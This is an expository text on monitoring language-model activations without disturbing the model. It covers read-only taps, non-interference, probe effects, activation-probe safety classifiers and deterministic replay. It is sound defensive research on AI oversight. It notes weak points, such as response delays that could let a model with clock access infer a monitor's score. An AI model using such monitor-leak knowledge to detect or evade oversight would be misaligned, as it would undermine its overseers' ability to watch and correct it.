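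Now suppose that someone reaches into A and forces it to show heads, whatever the coin did. B still shows heads half the time. If she forces A to show tails, B shows heads half the time again. Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani built a measure of causal influence on this kind of test. As *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) sets it out, with "set a" here standing for forcing A to the value a, the information flow from A to B is

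flow(A → B) = Σₐ p(a) Σ_b p(b | set a) × log₂ [ p(b | set a) / q(b) ],

where q(b) is the average of p(b | set a) over the values of a. The fraction compares B's behaviour when A has one particular value with its behaviour averaged over all of A's values. For the two receivers, both are ½, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the flow is 0 bits. If someone forces the coin instead, B follows it every time. The fraction is then 1 divided by ½, and the flow from the coin to B is 1 bit.

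Mutual information is therefore a poor measure of causal strength. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) makes the same objection, that a common cause can make mutual information positive when neither variable affects the other. Ay (2021), in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality*, shows that the usual way of dividing information between variables can even attribute it to the wrong one. In his example, Z copies Y and ignores X, but X and Y are correlated. When the correlation is perfect, X appears to provide the whole bit and Y nothing, because someone who knows X learns nothing more about Z from Y. In the coin example, A corresponds to X, the coin to Y and B to Z.

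Ay's solution groups together the values of X that can be swapped without changing how the mechanism produces Z. Since Z is a copy of Y, all the values of X fall into one group. Knowing only the group tells us nothing about Z, so the causal flow from X is 0 and Ay assigns the full bit to Y. The 2020 version of *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* explains that this method avoids forcing values because doing so perturbs the system, which makes it unclear how far the result describes the system when nobody interferes. But the method requires knowledge of the mechanism, because the correlations alone don't show whether B copies the coin or copies A.

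Ay uses the term "ghost channel" for a hypothetical channel that someone can compute from the probabilities although no such mechanism exists. The term suits the link between Dretske's two receivers because a person can use that link to make predictions but cannot send anything through it.

Mutual information measures how well a monitor's readings predict the model's state while the whole setup works normally. Causal flow from the model to the monitor indicates whether the readings would change if something changed the model alone. A fully isolated monitor can have as much mutual information with the model as any other monitor, but the causal flow from the model to it is always 0. If a hardware fault altered one activation in the running model, the isolated monitor's readings would stay the same.

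### How certain must a signal be?

Real channels have noise. Suppose the line to A reverses one toss in ten at random. The mutual information between A and B falls from 1 bit to about 0.53, and the causal flow remains 0. When A shows heads, the probability that B shows heads is 0.9, so on Dretske's definition A no longer carries the information that B shows heads.

Dretske had three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G, each at 0.91, but not that s is both, since the probability of both might be below 0.9. Second, a lower threshold would violate what he called the xerox principle, which holds that if C carries the information that B occurred, and B carries the information that A occurred, then C must carry the information that A occurred. With two links at 0.91 each, the probability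 across the chain could be about 0.83. Third, any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary. If someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, we do not know before looking that it is red.

The philosopher Patrick Suppes replied that almost nothing outside an idealised world meets this standard. In *Probability and information*, he describes calling his lawyer's office, which does not know where the lawyer is but knows his travel plans. Suppes concludes that the lawyer is almost certainly on the East Coast, and it would be odd to say that the office gave him no information. Particle counters always miss some particles and register some that are not there, but physicists still learn from them. Suppes did not accept the xerox argument either, writing that information decays as people copy it and that we expect this and allow for it.

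Dretske answered the general worry by saying that we calculate probabilities against conditions we treat as fixed. A voltmeter's spring could weaken, but as long as it is sound, we do not count that possibility as noise. His *Epistemology and Information* develops the point with the example of an instrument that has new batteries. New batteries have a small chance of being defective, but if these ones work, that chance does not reduce the information the instrument delivers. The channel must be reliable, but the user need not have checked it, and it could have been unreliable.

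This deals with possible breakdowns, but not with a counter that misses particles even when it works properly. Suppes seems right that such a counter provides information, and mutual information measures how much. Dretske may still be right about knowledge, since nobody knows that a ball is red just because most of the balls are. A monitor's user can often act on a 0.9 probability that the model is in a certain state without claiming to know that it is.

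Treating conditions as fixed is riskier when the monitor is isolated. A thermometer in the west room can break, but it normally responds if someone opens a window there, while the east room's thermometer does not. An isolated monitor relies on assumptions about the model's weights, inputs and hardware, and its own readings cannot show when one of those assumptions is false.

Another of Dretske's examples concerns monitors that are reliable only some of the time. Eight employees choose one of themselves at random for an unpleasant job and send their employer a memo with the name. If the memo is always accurate, it carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. But suppose Barbara is in delicate health, and her colleagues have agreed to write "Herman" if she is chosen. A memo that names Herman now leaves two equally likely candidates, and the memos carry 2.75 bits on average. A memo that names Nancy is still always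 right. Does it let the employer know that Nancy was chosen, if he would have trusted a memo naming Herman just as readily?

In 1981 Dretske held that it does, because the particular signal is what counts. Others object that nobody gains knowledge by trusting a source that sometimes misleads, even on an occasion when it is reliable. In the later paper he leaves the choice open. An overseer who trusts all of a monitor's readings equally is in the employer's position. If she found out which readings were ambiguous, she could disregard those and rely on the others, whichever side is right about what counts as knowledge.

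### Observing the centre of the sun

Scientists use "observe" to mean something between seeing and knowing. Dudley Shapere examined this use in *The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy* (1982), mainly through the detection of neutrinos from the sun. Nuclear reactions in the sun's core produce both light and neutrinos. Matter absorbs and re-emits the light countless times on its way to the surface, which takes many thousands of years, so the light that leaves the sun carries little direct trace of conditions in the core. Neutrinos hardly interact with matter, so they pass straight out and reach the earth in about eight minutes. There, a few of them turn chlorine atoms in a huge underground tank into argon. Astrophysicists said that this let them observe the core directly, whereas they could only infer its state from sunlight.

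Shapere took what they said literally. Fortin and colleagues summarise his proposal as saying that we directly observe a thing if an appropriate receptor receives information that comes from the thing without interference. Nobody has to have a visual experience of the core. This helps answer whether a machine can observe anything, since a tank of cleaning fluid can be the receptor.

One objection is that getting from a few argon atoms to the centre of the sun takes so much theory about nuclear reactions, neutrinos and chlorine that it looks like inference. Shapere held that scientists always rely on background knowledge when they observe, and that using well-established knowledge does not make an observation indirect. But then observing the core with neutrinos can differ from inferring its state from sunlight only in what happens to the signal on its way to Earth, and physicists can be wrong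 about that. The chlorine detector registered only about a third of the neutrinos that theory predicted. Later experiments showed that many neutrinos change on the way into types that the chlorine could not register, so the signal was altered more than it had seemed in 1982. It still came from the core, so it would be strange to conclude that nobody had observed the core, but directness now looks like a matter of degree.

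Under Shapere's criterion, a monitor that receives a nearly unaltered copy of an activation observes it directly, and one that receives a heavily processed summary observes it less directly. A fully isolated monitor does not directly observe the model, because nothing reaches it from the model. But in Shapere's example, neutrinos leave the sun whether or not anyone has built a detector, and detecting them does not affect the sun's core. Direct observation in his sense is therefore possible under one-way isolation, where the model affects the monitor but the monitor does not affect the model.

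### Detecting a bomb without setting it off

Sometimes the evidence for a state is that a detector registered nothing. Fortin and colleagues describe a tube in which a device at the midpoint emits a particle towards one end or the other. Only one end has a detector. If it has registered nothing after enough time, the particle must have gone the other way. On the epistemic interpretation of information, someone who then checks the detector has observed the particle's presence at the far end. On the physical interpretation, she has observed only the end with the detector and inferred that the particle is at the other.

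Quantum physics provides a stranger case. In *Quantum Mechanical Interaction-Free Measurements* (1993), Avshalom Elitzur and Lev Vaidman imagined a stock of bombs, some live and some duds. A live bomb explodes if its trigger absorbs a single photon, while a dud lets the photon pass undisturbed. The problem is to find a live bomb without exploding it. Ordinary inspection fails because any light that reveals the trigger also sets off the bomb.

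Their method sends one photon at a time into a half-silvered mirror, from which it can take two paths. Ordinary mirrors bring the paths back together at a second half-silvered mirror, which has two exits, one leading to detector C and the other to detector D. Each photon behaves like a wave that takes both paths. The experimenters adjust the path lengths so that the two parts of the wave reinforce each other towards C and cancel towards D. If both paths are clear, every photon arrives at C.

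They then place a bomb on one path. If it is a dud, nothing changes and the photon arrives at C. If it is live, it blocks its path and there is no second part of the wave to cancel the first. The possible outcomes for a live bomb are as follows:

| Outcome | Probability | What the experimenters learn |
|---|---|---|
| The bomb explodes | 50% | It was live |
| The photon arrives at C | 25% | Nothing certain, since a dud gives the same result |
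| The photon arrives at D | 25% | It is live and has not exploded |

Retesting whenever the photon arrives at C can save a third of the live bombs in the long run. More elaborate versions of the test, which probe the same object many times very weakly, can in principle bring the risk of an explosion close to zero.

Whether this is "interaction-free" depends on what counts as an interaction. In a successful trial the bomb absorbs no photon, and its trigger is untouched in the ordinary sense. But a live bomb gives different results from a dud only because its trigger can absorb light, and the physical description of the experiment must include that interaction even for trials in which no absorption occurs. A successful trial can also change a delicate enough object. If the trigger were a single atom whose position was spread over several places, detecting a photon at D would leave the atom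 located on the photon's path.

The experiment is not a case of full isolation. Replacing a dud with a live bomb changes where the photon can go, so the bomb affects the detectors. If half the bombs are duds, the causal flow from the type of bomb to the outcome is about 0.55 bits. The method reduces the influence in the other direction, from the measurement to the bomb, but the basic version still destroys half the live bombs on the first attempt.

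The method does not work on the states of ordinary digital hardware. It needs a particle that can take two paths at once, and an object whose state determines whether one of them is blocked. A computer stores a bit as a voltage or a charge that typically involves many electrons, all in constant contact with their surroundings. The circuits that read the bit do not keep anything in two paths at once, so there is no interference for the bit to destroy. The method is also much less necessary here, because digital circuits can copy a value and leave the original available for the rest of the computation.

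## Copying a model's activations without affecting the model

Digital circuits can copy a value without changing the original, so one-way isolation is easy to achieve in a language model's arithmetic. The difficulties come from the hardware and software that carry out that arithmetic.

### A read-only tap

Suppose a monitor watches layer 16 of a model with 32 layers. For each token, the following happens:

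1. Layer 16 computes its list of 4,096 numbers and writes the list to memory.
2. A few lines of added code, the tap, copy the list to another place in memory.
3. A probe multiplies each number in the copy by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score.
4. The monitoring software records the score and raises an alert if it is above a threshold.

Layer 17 reads the original list, just as it would if no copy had been made. If layer 16 had computed different numbers, the score would have been different. But if someone replaced the copy with zeros, only the score would change.

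Programmers have to make sure the probe works on a copy of the list, because a bug in a probe working on the original could overwrite some of the numbers before layer 17 reads them. The researchers who replaced Claude's "spider" pattern with "ant" did so by writing new numbers back at the same kind of access point. Code that can read activations can often change them too, unless the system gives it read-only access to that part of memory.

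### Why copying a bit need not disturb it

A processor usually represents a bit as a voltage, with a low range counting as 0 and a high range as 1. A circuit that reads the bit draws a tiny current, which shifts the voltage slightly but leaves it in the same range. The next circuit produces a full-strength voltage from the power supply, so these shifts do not add up.

Main memory typically stores each bit as a charge on a capacitor, and reading the bit drains the charge. The memory chip therefore amplifies what it has read and writes it back as part of the same operation, so the program gets the same number next time.

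Copying a bit is a physical interaction. It leaves the computation unchanged only because the disturbance is too small to turn a 0 into a 1, or because the hardware corrects it. On faulty hardware, reading a bit can disrupt the computation. An anecdote on the website Fourmilab describes a computer that failed at random while its maintenance panel displayed a particular register, a small store inside the processor. The register had a weak component, and the display drew current from it. Maintenance staff displayed a different register when they ran their diagnostics, so the fault disappeared.

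Quantum bits are different in principle. A quantum bit can be in a superposition of 0 and 1, written a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. Measuring it gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|², and leaves the bit in whichever state the measurement found. The original superposition is gone. Making a copy first would not help. A device that correctly copies 0s and 1s turns an equal superposition into the joint state

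(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2,

in which the two bits always agree. Two independent copies of the original would instead be in the state

(|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)/2.

Physicists have proved that no device can copy every unknown quantum state, a result called the no-cloning theorem. It does not apply to ordinary bits, because a device can reliably tell their two possible states apart. Language models run on ordinary bits, so quantum measurement gives no reason to think that reading an activation must change it.

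### A formal test of non-interference

Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) introduced a formal definition of what it means for one party to have no effect on another. The paper was about computer security, where users with access to secrets must not affect what other users see. The research institute SRI, whose computer scientists developed the theory, explains that one domain does not interfere with another if none of its actions can influence the outputs the other later receives.

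Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture notes, gives the definition in terms of states and commands. A system starts in some initial state, and each command from a user moves it to a new one. Let w be a sequence of commands, let s(w) be the state after all of them, and let out(s, u) be what user u can observe in state s. For a group of users G, let purge(w) be the same sequence with G's commands removed. Then G does not interfere with another group G′ if

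out(s(w), u) = out(s(purge(w)), u)

for every sequence w and every user u in G′.

To apply this to monitoring, let G be the monitor and G′ the model, and count the model's activations and tokens as what it "observes". In one possible sequence, layer 16 computes, the tap copies the activations, the probe scores the copy, and layer 17 computes. Purging the monitor's actions leaves only the two layers' computations. The read-only tap passes the test because its copy and the score go to places in memory that no layer reads. The test covers every possible sequence, so the monitor would interfere if its alert software overwrote an activation on even one prompt in a billion.

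The monitor plays the role of the user with access to secrets. It is allowed to receive any information about the model, but its actions must not affect what the model computes.

The definition holds everyone else's commands fixed, so it misses the monitor's influence through people who act on its readings. For example, if an operator stops the model because of an alert, purging removes the alert from the sequence but leaves the operator's command to stop. The model stops in both versions and the monitor passes, even though the operator would not have stopped the model without the alert. To count this influence, we have to put the operator in G with the monitor, so that purging also removes the command to stop and the two versions differ.

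A rival definition, nondeducibility, requires that one user be unable to work out anything about another's activity. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, regards it as a theory of information sharing, not of information flow. The two receivers that get the result of one coin toss share information, although none flows between them. Similarly, if a model and its monitor receive the same prompt, the model's state may be evidence about the monitor's state even though the monitor has not influenced it. This would violate nondeducibility but not non-interference, which is the property that one-way isolation needs. McLean also found that treating causal factors properly in such theories is "very tricky".

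### Bypass Observation

In *Bypass Observation*, Tong and Yu (2026) propose building permanent read-only taps into language models. They attach an "observation head" to each of several layers. In the simplest version, the head turns the layer's activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary, as the model does after its last layer. A person could then follow which tokens the model's predictions favour from layer to layer. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

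Its design rests on three axioms:

- **Non-interference:** no layer's function or input contains the output of any head.
- **Parameter sharing:** different layers may use the same head.
- **Conditional readout:** a head may take the layer's number as an extra input, since the same activations can play different roles at different depths.

Only the non-interference axiom concerns isolation. This axiom describes how the parts connect, whereas Goguen and Meseguer's definition compares what happens with and without the monitor. The axiom is easier to check because an engineer can read the code but cannot run every possible sequence. However, Tong and Yu acknowledge that it guarantees the same outputs only if the hardware is deterministic and the numerical routines are identical with and without the heads.

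They compare a reasoning trace to a draft that the reasoner writes and then continues from, and the output of the heads to subtitles, which can be edited without changing the film. The comparison holds only while nobody feeds the heads' output back to the model, whether by adding it to the model's input or by computing training rewards from it.

Reading out the whole vocabulary at every layer is expensive. To see why, count the multiplications for one token at one layer, where d is the length of the list of activations. The attention block uses four matrices of size d × d, which takes 4d² multiplications. The feedforward block expands the list to length 4d and shrinks it again, which takes 8d². The layer therefore needs about 12d² in total. (This leaves out the work of comparing the token with earlier ones, which for d = 4,096 becomes as large as the rest only at about 24,000 tokens.) An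 observation head multiplies the list by a matrix of size d × V, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With a head on every layer, the extra cost as a fraction of the original is

dV / 12d² = V / 12d.

Real layers depart from 12d², so Tong and Yu also made estimates for particular models:

| Model | V | d | V/(12d) | Estimate for the actual design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 32,000 | 8,192 | 33% | 31% |
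| GPT-3 175B | 50,257 | 12,288 | 34% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 152,064 | 3,584 | 354% | 234% |
| Llama-3 8B | 128,256 | 4,096 | 261% | 241% |

The formula is least accurate for Qwen2.5, whose wide feedforward blocks raise the compute for a layer to about 18d². For Llama-3 8B, decoding a layer takes more than twice as much compute as running it. Storage is also a problem. For a thousand-token text, scoring 128,256 vocabulary items for each token at each of 32 layers produces about 4.1 billion numbers, compared with 131 million in the activations being decoded.

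Tong and Yu suggest several ways to reduce the overhead, such as decoding only some layers or using a vocabulary of about 8,000 items. The smaller vocabulary would cut the overhead for Llama-3 8B from 241 to about 15 per cent. They also suggest replacing the large matrix with two thin ones, with an intermediate result of, say, 64 numbers, which would cut the overhead to about 4 per cent. Nobody has yet shown how much useful information these changes would preserve.

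A linear probe on one layer takes very little computation by comparison. With d = 4,096 and 32 layers, the model performs about 12 × 4,096² × 32 ≈ 6.4 billion multiplications per token, and the probe adds 4,096, less than a millionth of that. But the probe detects only one property, which someone has to choose in advance, while a vocabulary readout might reveal something an overseer had not thought to look for.

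### How a read-only tap can still affect the model

Tong and Yu warn that a monitor can use computing resources even if it leaves the model's mathematical input unchanged. Copying activations uses memory bandwidth, the probe needs processor time, and the software has to schedule both around the model's own work. As a result, the model may produce its tokens slightly later.

A delay alone does not alter the activations, since layer 17 does the same sums no matter when it starts. But the tap can change the activations indirectly if it changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, because rounding can make the result depend on that order. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Then 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

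Servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software may use different routines for batches of different sizes. These routines can add the same numbers in different orders, which can change the last digits of the activations. A monitor that delays a request or takes up memory can therefore alter the activations by changing which requests share a batch. These differences are also an obstacle to replay. The tap can change the routine directly, too. Software often merges two steps to save time and never stores the number in between, so a tap that needs this number makes the software do the steps separately.

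Most such differences have no visible effect. But occasionally two tokens are nearly tied, and a change in the last digit alters which one the software picks. The rest of the text may then differ, because the model takes the chosen token as input.

Programmers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. In *A debugger for concurrent programs*, Gait (1985) used "probe effect" to name the possibility that a debugger hides the errors it is meant to reveal. (A "probe" here is any measuring instrument, not a classifier trained on activations.) Concurrent programs run several tasks at the same time, and their results can depend on which task gets to a shared piece of data first.

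*Software Debugging*, a textbook-style chapter, describes two tasks that share a number X, which starts at 0. Each task loads X, adds 1 and stores the result. If one task finishes before the other starts, X ends up as 2, but if both load X before either stores it, both store 1 and one addition is lost. A debugger that slows down one of the tasks may keep them from overlapping, so that the error doesn't occur during debugging.

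The probe effect is not always serious in practice. Gait planted synchronisation errors in some test programs and located them despite the effect. His paper on it, *A Probe Effect in Concurrent Programs*, appeared the following year. Other programmers have used the effect to find errors. Ben-Asher, Eytani and colleagues studied "noise makers", tools that make a program switch between tasks at chosen points so that hidden errors are more likely to appear.

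Within a single pass, a language model is much less vulnerable than these programs, because each layer runs only after the one before it finishes. AI agents are more vulnerable. If several agents exchange messages, slowing one down may change which message another reads first. Even a single agent may get a different result if its web search runs a second later.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the isolation. A rounding shift caused by the tap's presence, whatever the probe's score, is essentially noise. The model's outputs are no longer exactly what they would have been, but the shift gives the model no information about the reading, and there is no obvious reason for it to make the model's behaviour better or worse on average. An influence that varies with the reading would be more worrying. Developers can look for both kinds by running the same prompts with the monitor on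 and off, keeping the batches and random draws fixed, and comparing the activations bit by bit. This test can reveal interference on the prompts they try, but cannot rule it out on others.

### Logging, separate hardware and one-way links

A monitor can reduce the disturbance by recording as little as possible during the run and leaving the analysis until afterwards. LeBlanc and Mellor-Crummey (1987) did this in *Debugging Parallel Programs with Instant Replay*. Their system numbered each version of a shared object and recorded which version each task used, instead of saving the data that the tasks exchanged. A programmer could then rerun the program with the same inputs, force the same order of events, and examine everything at leisure.

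Because nobody can predict which run will go wrong, LeBlanc and Mellor-Crummey wanted recording to have low enough overhead to leave on in every run. Leaving it on also helps with isolation. If every run includes the same recording, its effect on timing is always part of how the program works, so observed runs no longer differ from ordinary ones. The recording still has an influence, but it cannot make the model behave well only when someone is watching.

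For a language model, the log could contain the inputs and the sampled tokens, which take up a few kilobytes for a thousand-token text. At two bytes per number, logging one layer's activations, with 4,096 numbers per token, takes about 8 megabytes for the same text, and logging all 32 layers takes about 260 megabytes. Storing the activations removes the probe's computation from the run, but copying them still creates memory traffic.

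A monitor on separate hardware doesn't compete with the model for processor time. *Software Debugging* notes that monitors that don't change the order of events are usually built in hardware. With its own processor and memory, a monitor can run a large decoder without slowing the model down, though the model's machine still has to send it the activations. If that machine waits for the monitor to confirm each delivery, a slow monitor can still delay the model.

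A data diode is a network link that physically carries data in only one direction, so the monitor cannot send signals back to the model through it. One example is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. Because the receiver cannot return even an acknowledgement, the sender cannot confirm that the data arrived, and engineers have to send extra data that the receiver can use to correct errors. If the monitor falls behind, it loses readings while the model keeps running at the same speed.

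Even with a diode, the model's side of the link must use resources to make and send the copy. The diode blocks signals from the monitor to the model, but it doesn't check what the model sends. Most importantly, a monitor behind a diode cannot stop a response by itself. Acting on its alerts requires another path back to the model, such as an operator who reads the alert and gives a command.

### Activation probes in use

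Kramár and colleagues, whose work informed the probes that Google put into Gemini, tested many designs for their cyberattack probes. A simple linear probe scores every token and averages the scores, so a short harmful request disappears in a very long prompt. The probe they selected for further tests takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. They compared the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they instructed to classify the same prompts:

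| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 1.05% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |

In the overall figure, a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because nearly all real requests are harmless. The figure also hides weak performance on attacks that a language model had reworded to disguise them. The selected probe missed 42 per cent of these, and Flash missed 21 per cent. The probe did best as a first filter. A system that sent only the uncertain cases to Flash made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone for about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. All these figures come from test sets, so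 error rates in actual use could differ.

Anthropic built a similar two-stage system for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its earlier system used separate language models to read the text going in and out. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), this added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The newer system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), starts with a linear probe that reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at every layer while the model writes its response. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a second classifier, based on the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the conversation. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the second classifier at 0.45.

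Reading every layer need not require much memory traffic. A linear score is a sum, so the software can in principle compute each layer's contribution as the layer finishes and keep only a running total. Smoothing the score from token to token also requires storing only one number. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe uses about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate language model.

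They tested the system on real traffic for a month, from December 2025 to January 2026. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal. It used 3.5 per cent as much computation as their version of the older system. If that version added about as much computation as the published 23.7 per cent, the new system adds less than 1 per cent to the computation needed to run the model. Their version of the older system refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic, so the improvement in refusals is smaller than a comparison with the published 0.38 per cent suggests.

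In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded attempts to get around the safeguards, the best probe on its own missed about 1.4 per cent, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. The probe also made different mistakes from the classifiers that read text. Its scores correlated less with the text classifiers' scores than those did with each other, and combining it with a text classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers. This is some evidence that activations give a monitor useful signals it would not get from the text, even though both kinds of classifier were trained on the same conversations.

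The month-long trial was a "shadow deployment", in which a system scores real traffic without acting on the scores. This comes close to one-way isolation. Once the system goes live, a flag stops the response. Even a conversation that the system eventually allows may be affected if the model has to wait for the second classifier or share hardware with it. The delay then depends on the probe's score, so the timing of the response carries a little information about that score back to the model's side. A model that only receives text cannot measure the delay, but one that can run programs has access to a clock.

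## Working out the states without reading the running model

Even a read-only tap takes up some of the model's memory and processor time, and it can change how the model's calculations are rounded. A monitor that attaches nothing to the running model avoids these effects, but it has to work out the internal states indirectly. It might infer them from the text the model writes, recompute them on another machine, or analyse the weights without running the model.

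### Observability

Engineers often need to know a quantity they cannot measure. Control theory, the mathematics of tracking and steering systems, has a test for whether they can calculate it from what they do measure. A system is observable if someone who knows how it works can watch its outputs for long enough to calculate the state it started in, and from that every later state.

The engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced the idea for linear systems. In these, the state x is a list of n numbers. A matrix A turns each state into the next, and a matrix C produces the output y that the observer sees:

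x(t+1) = A x(t),  y(t) = C x(t).

The first output is C x(0). By the second output the state has moved on one step, so the observer sees CA x(0), and after another step she sees CA² x(0). Every output gives her more equations about the same unknown, x(0). She can solve them if the matrix made by stacking

C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹

has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are independent of one another. Waiting longer than n steps doesn't help, because every higher power of A is a combination of the lower ones.

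Suppose a toy train runs along a straight track without friction. Its state is its position in metres and its velocity in metres per step. Each step adds the velocity to the position and leaves the velocity alone, so

A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]].

An observer who sees only the position has C = [1, 0] and CA = [1, 1]. These rows are independent, so the rank is 2 and the system is observable. If she sees the train at 5 metres and then at 8, its velocity must be 3, although she never measured it.

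An observer who sees only the velocity has C = [0, 1]. CA is also [0, 1], so the rank is 1. She sees a velocity of 3 at every step and can't tell where the train is on the track, because its position never affects its velocity.

A state can also stay hidden even though it affects the output. If two lamps light a room and a meter shows only the total brightness, both lamps affect the reading, but nobody can work out each lamp's brightness from it. Here A keeps each lamp's brightness constant and C is [1, 1], so every row of the stacked matrix is [1, 1] and the rank is again 1.

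The rank condition assumes that the observer knows A and C exactly and that her readings have no errors. If each position reading could be wrong by a metre, the velocity she calculates from two successive readings could be wrong by 2 metres per step. Using readings ten steps apart would reduce this error to 0.2 metres per step. Her estimate would also be wrong if somebody pushed the train without telling her.

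Observability is compatible with one-way isolation. The train affects the observer's readings, and she doesn't have to do anything to the train.

### What a model's text reveals

In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) asked whether someone who sees only a language model's text can work out its internal states. Partly in jest, they phrased this as whether the models have "feelings", meaning states that change over time without showing in the output. The rank condition applies to linear systems, and language models are nonlinear, so Liu and colleagues argued directly from how a model generates text.

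At each step, the model works from a window of the latest c tokens, including those it has just written, and nothing else needs to carry over from the step before. (Software usually stores some activations to save time, but it could recompute them from the tokens.) Someone who has seen the model write t tokens knows the last t tokens in the window, and after c tokens she knows all of it. If she also knows the starting prompt, she knows the whole window from the beginning. The weights and the window determine the activations, so only one sequence of internal states fits what she has seen.

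Each token omits most of the internal state, and Liu and colleagues agree that infinitely many sets of activations could lead to the same token. The observer can still narrow them down to one because she knows everything the model took in before it chose that token.

The theorem also shows only that a single answer exists, which doesn't mean that anyone can find it. Someone who has the text but not the weights cannot calculate any of the activations. With the weights, she could find them by running the model on the text, which is a replay. So the theorem gives a condition for replay to work, but no alternative to it.

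A user may be unable to work out a model's internal states when part of the input is hidden. Companies often give a model instructions, called a system prompt, that its users don't see. Liu and colleagues put one of 100 different hidden tokens in front of ordinary sentences and had two models, GPT-2 and Llama-2 7B, continue the text, always choosing the most probable next token. Up to about 35 per cent of the hidden tokens led GPT-2 to produce exactly the same text, even after 100 tokens of output. For Llama-2 the figure was about 20 per cent. The internal states differed from one hidden token to another, but a user could not have told from the identical text which of them had occurred.

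When the hidden item was a list of numbers that matched no word in the vocabulary, the largest group of cases with identical text made up about 70 per cent of the total for GPT-2 and 15 per cent for Llama-2. An observer can narrow the possibilities further by choosing the visible input. In a test on GPT-2 with 1,000 possible hidden tokens, an input designed to tell them apart cut the largest group to about 1 per cent, or around ten candidates. Liu and colleagues also showed that two different hidden prompts can produce the same text for a while and then diverge, so identical text up to some point does not establish that the states are the same.

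These percentages probably don't apply to current products. Both models are old and small, and one stray token in front of a sentence often makes little difference to what follows. A real system prompt is long and meant to change the model's behaviour. In current products too, someone can work out the internal states from the text only if they know the entire input, and the developer is more likely to know it than a user.

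Liu and colleagues' second theorem covers models that pass a list of numbers from each step to the next, which can carry more information than a token. They proved that for some of these models, the visible text does not determine the state. They also tested a simple version, in which a memory carried a mixture of the model's most probable next tokens from one step to the next. This time the observer knew the prompt and lacked only the number of tokens in the mixture, but still could not distinguish about 80 per cent of the possible settings for GPT-2 and 30 per cent for Llama-2.

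A looped Transformer, the design that GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses, doesn't necessarily have this problem. If only tokens pass from one generation step to the next, the tokens and weights still determine every activation, including those inside the loop.

### What a replay needs

To match the original run, the copy used in a replay needs:

- the same weights, stored in the same number format;
- the complete input, including any system prompt and any formatting that the software adds;
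- the tokens that the model sampled, or the sampling rule and the random seed, the starting number from which the software generates its random draws;
- everything that came in from outside during the run, such as search results, the contents of files and the output of other programs; and
- identical numerics, meaning the same arithmetic in the same order with the same rounding.

With all of these, the copy's activations must match the running model's at every layer, because the tokens determine the lists of numbers that enter the first layer, and each later layer works only from the output of earlier ones. The log or the seed then determines which token follows.

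If the log contains the sampled tokens, the copy can process the whole text in one pass instead of generating it, since it already has every token that each position depends on. An overseer can decide afterwards which layers to read and which probes to use. She could even apply a compute-heavy readout like Tong and Yu's, which scores the whole vocabulary at every layer, without slowing the original model.

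Replay's main drawback is that running the model again takes over a million times as much computation as a linear probe on a tap. Replay therefore suits random samples and suspicious cases better than monitoring all traffic.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Identical numerics is the hardest of the five requirements to meet. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported a relevant test in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). It sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and collected 1,000 tokens each time. The lab set the software to pick the most probable token at every step, so no random draw was involved. It still got 80 different answers, and the most common one came up only 78 times.

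All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, which reached the date of Feynman's birth. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 with "New York City". The answers split further at later tokens.

Thinking Machines Lab found that a language model's numbers can differ between runs of the same request because the size of the batch varies with how many other people are using the server. When a server processes exactly the same batch twice, it normally gets exactly the same numbers. Many programmers blame parallel hardware instead, because thousands of small processors add up parts of a sum and the rounding depends on the order in which they finish. The lab found that explanation mostly wrong for language models.

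For example, suppose the attention block has to combine information from 1,000 earlier positions. On a quiet server, the software might split the work into four parts of 250 to keep all the processors busy. On a busy server, other requests already keep them busy, so one processor can handle all 1,000. The rounding differs between the two cases, which can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. The server as a whole is deterministic, but a user cannot see the other requests that affect hers.

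The researchers fixed this by making the software divide each sum in the same way regardless of the load. With 1,000 positions and a fixed part size of 256, it always uses three parts of 256 and one of 232. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with a first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one, although the researchers had not tried hard to optimise it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes follow-up work that added the same approach to SGLang, a program for serving language models to many users at once.

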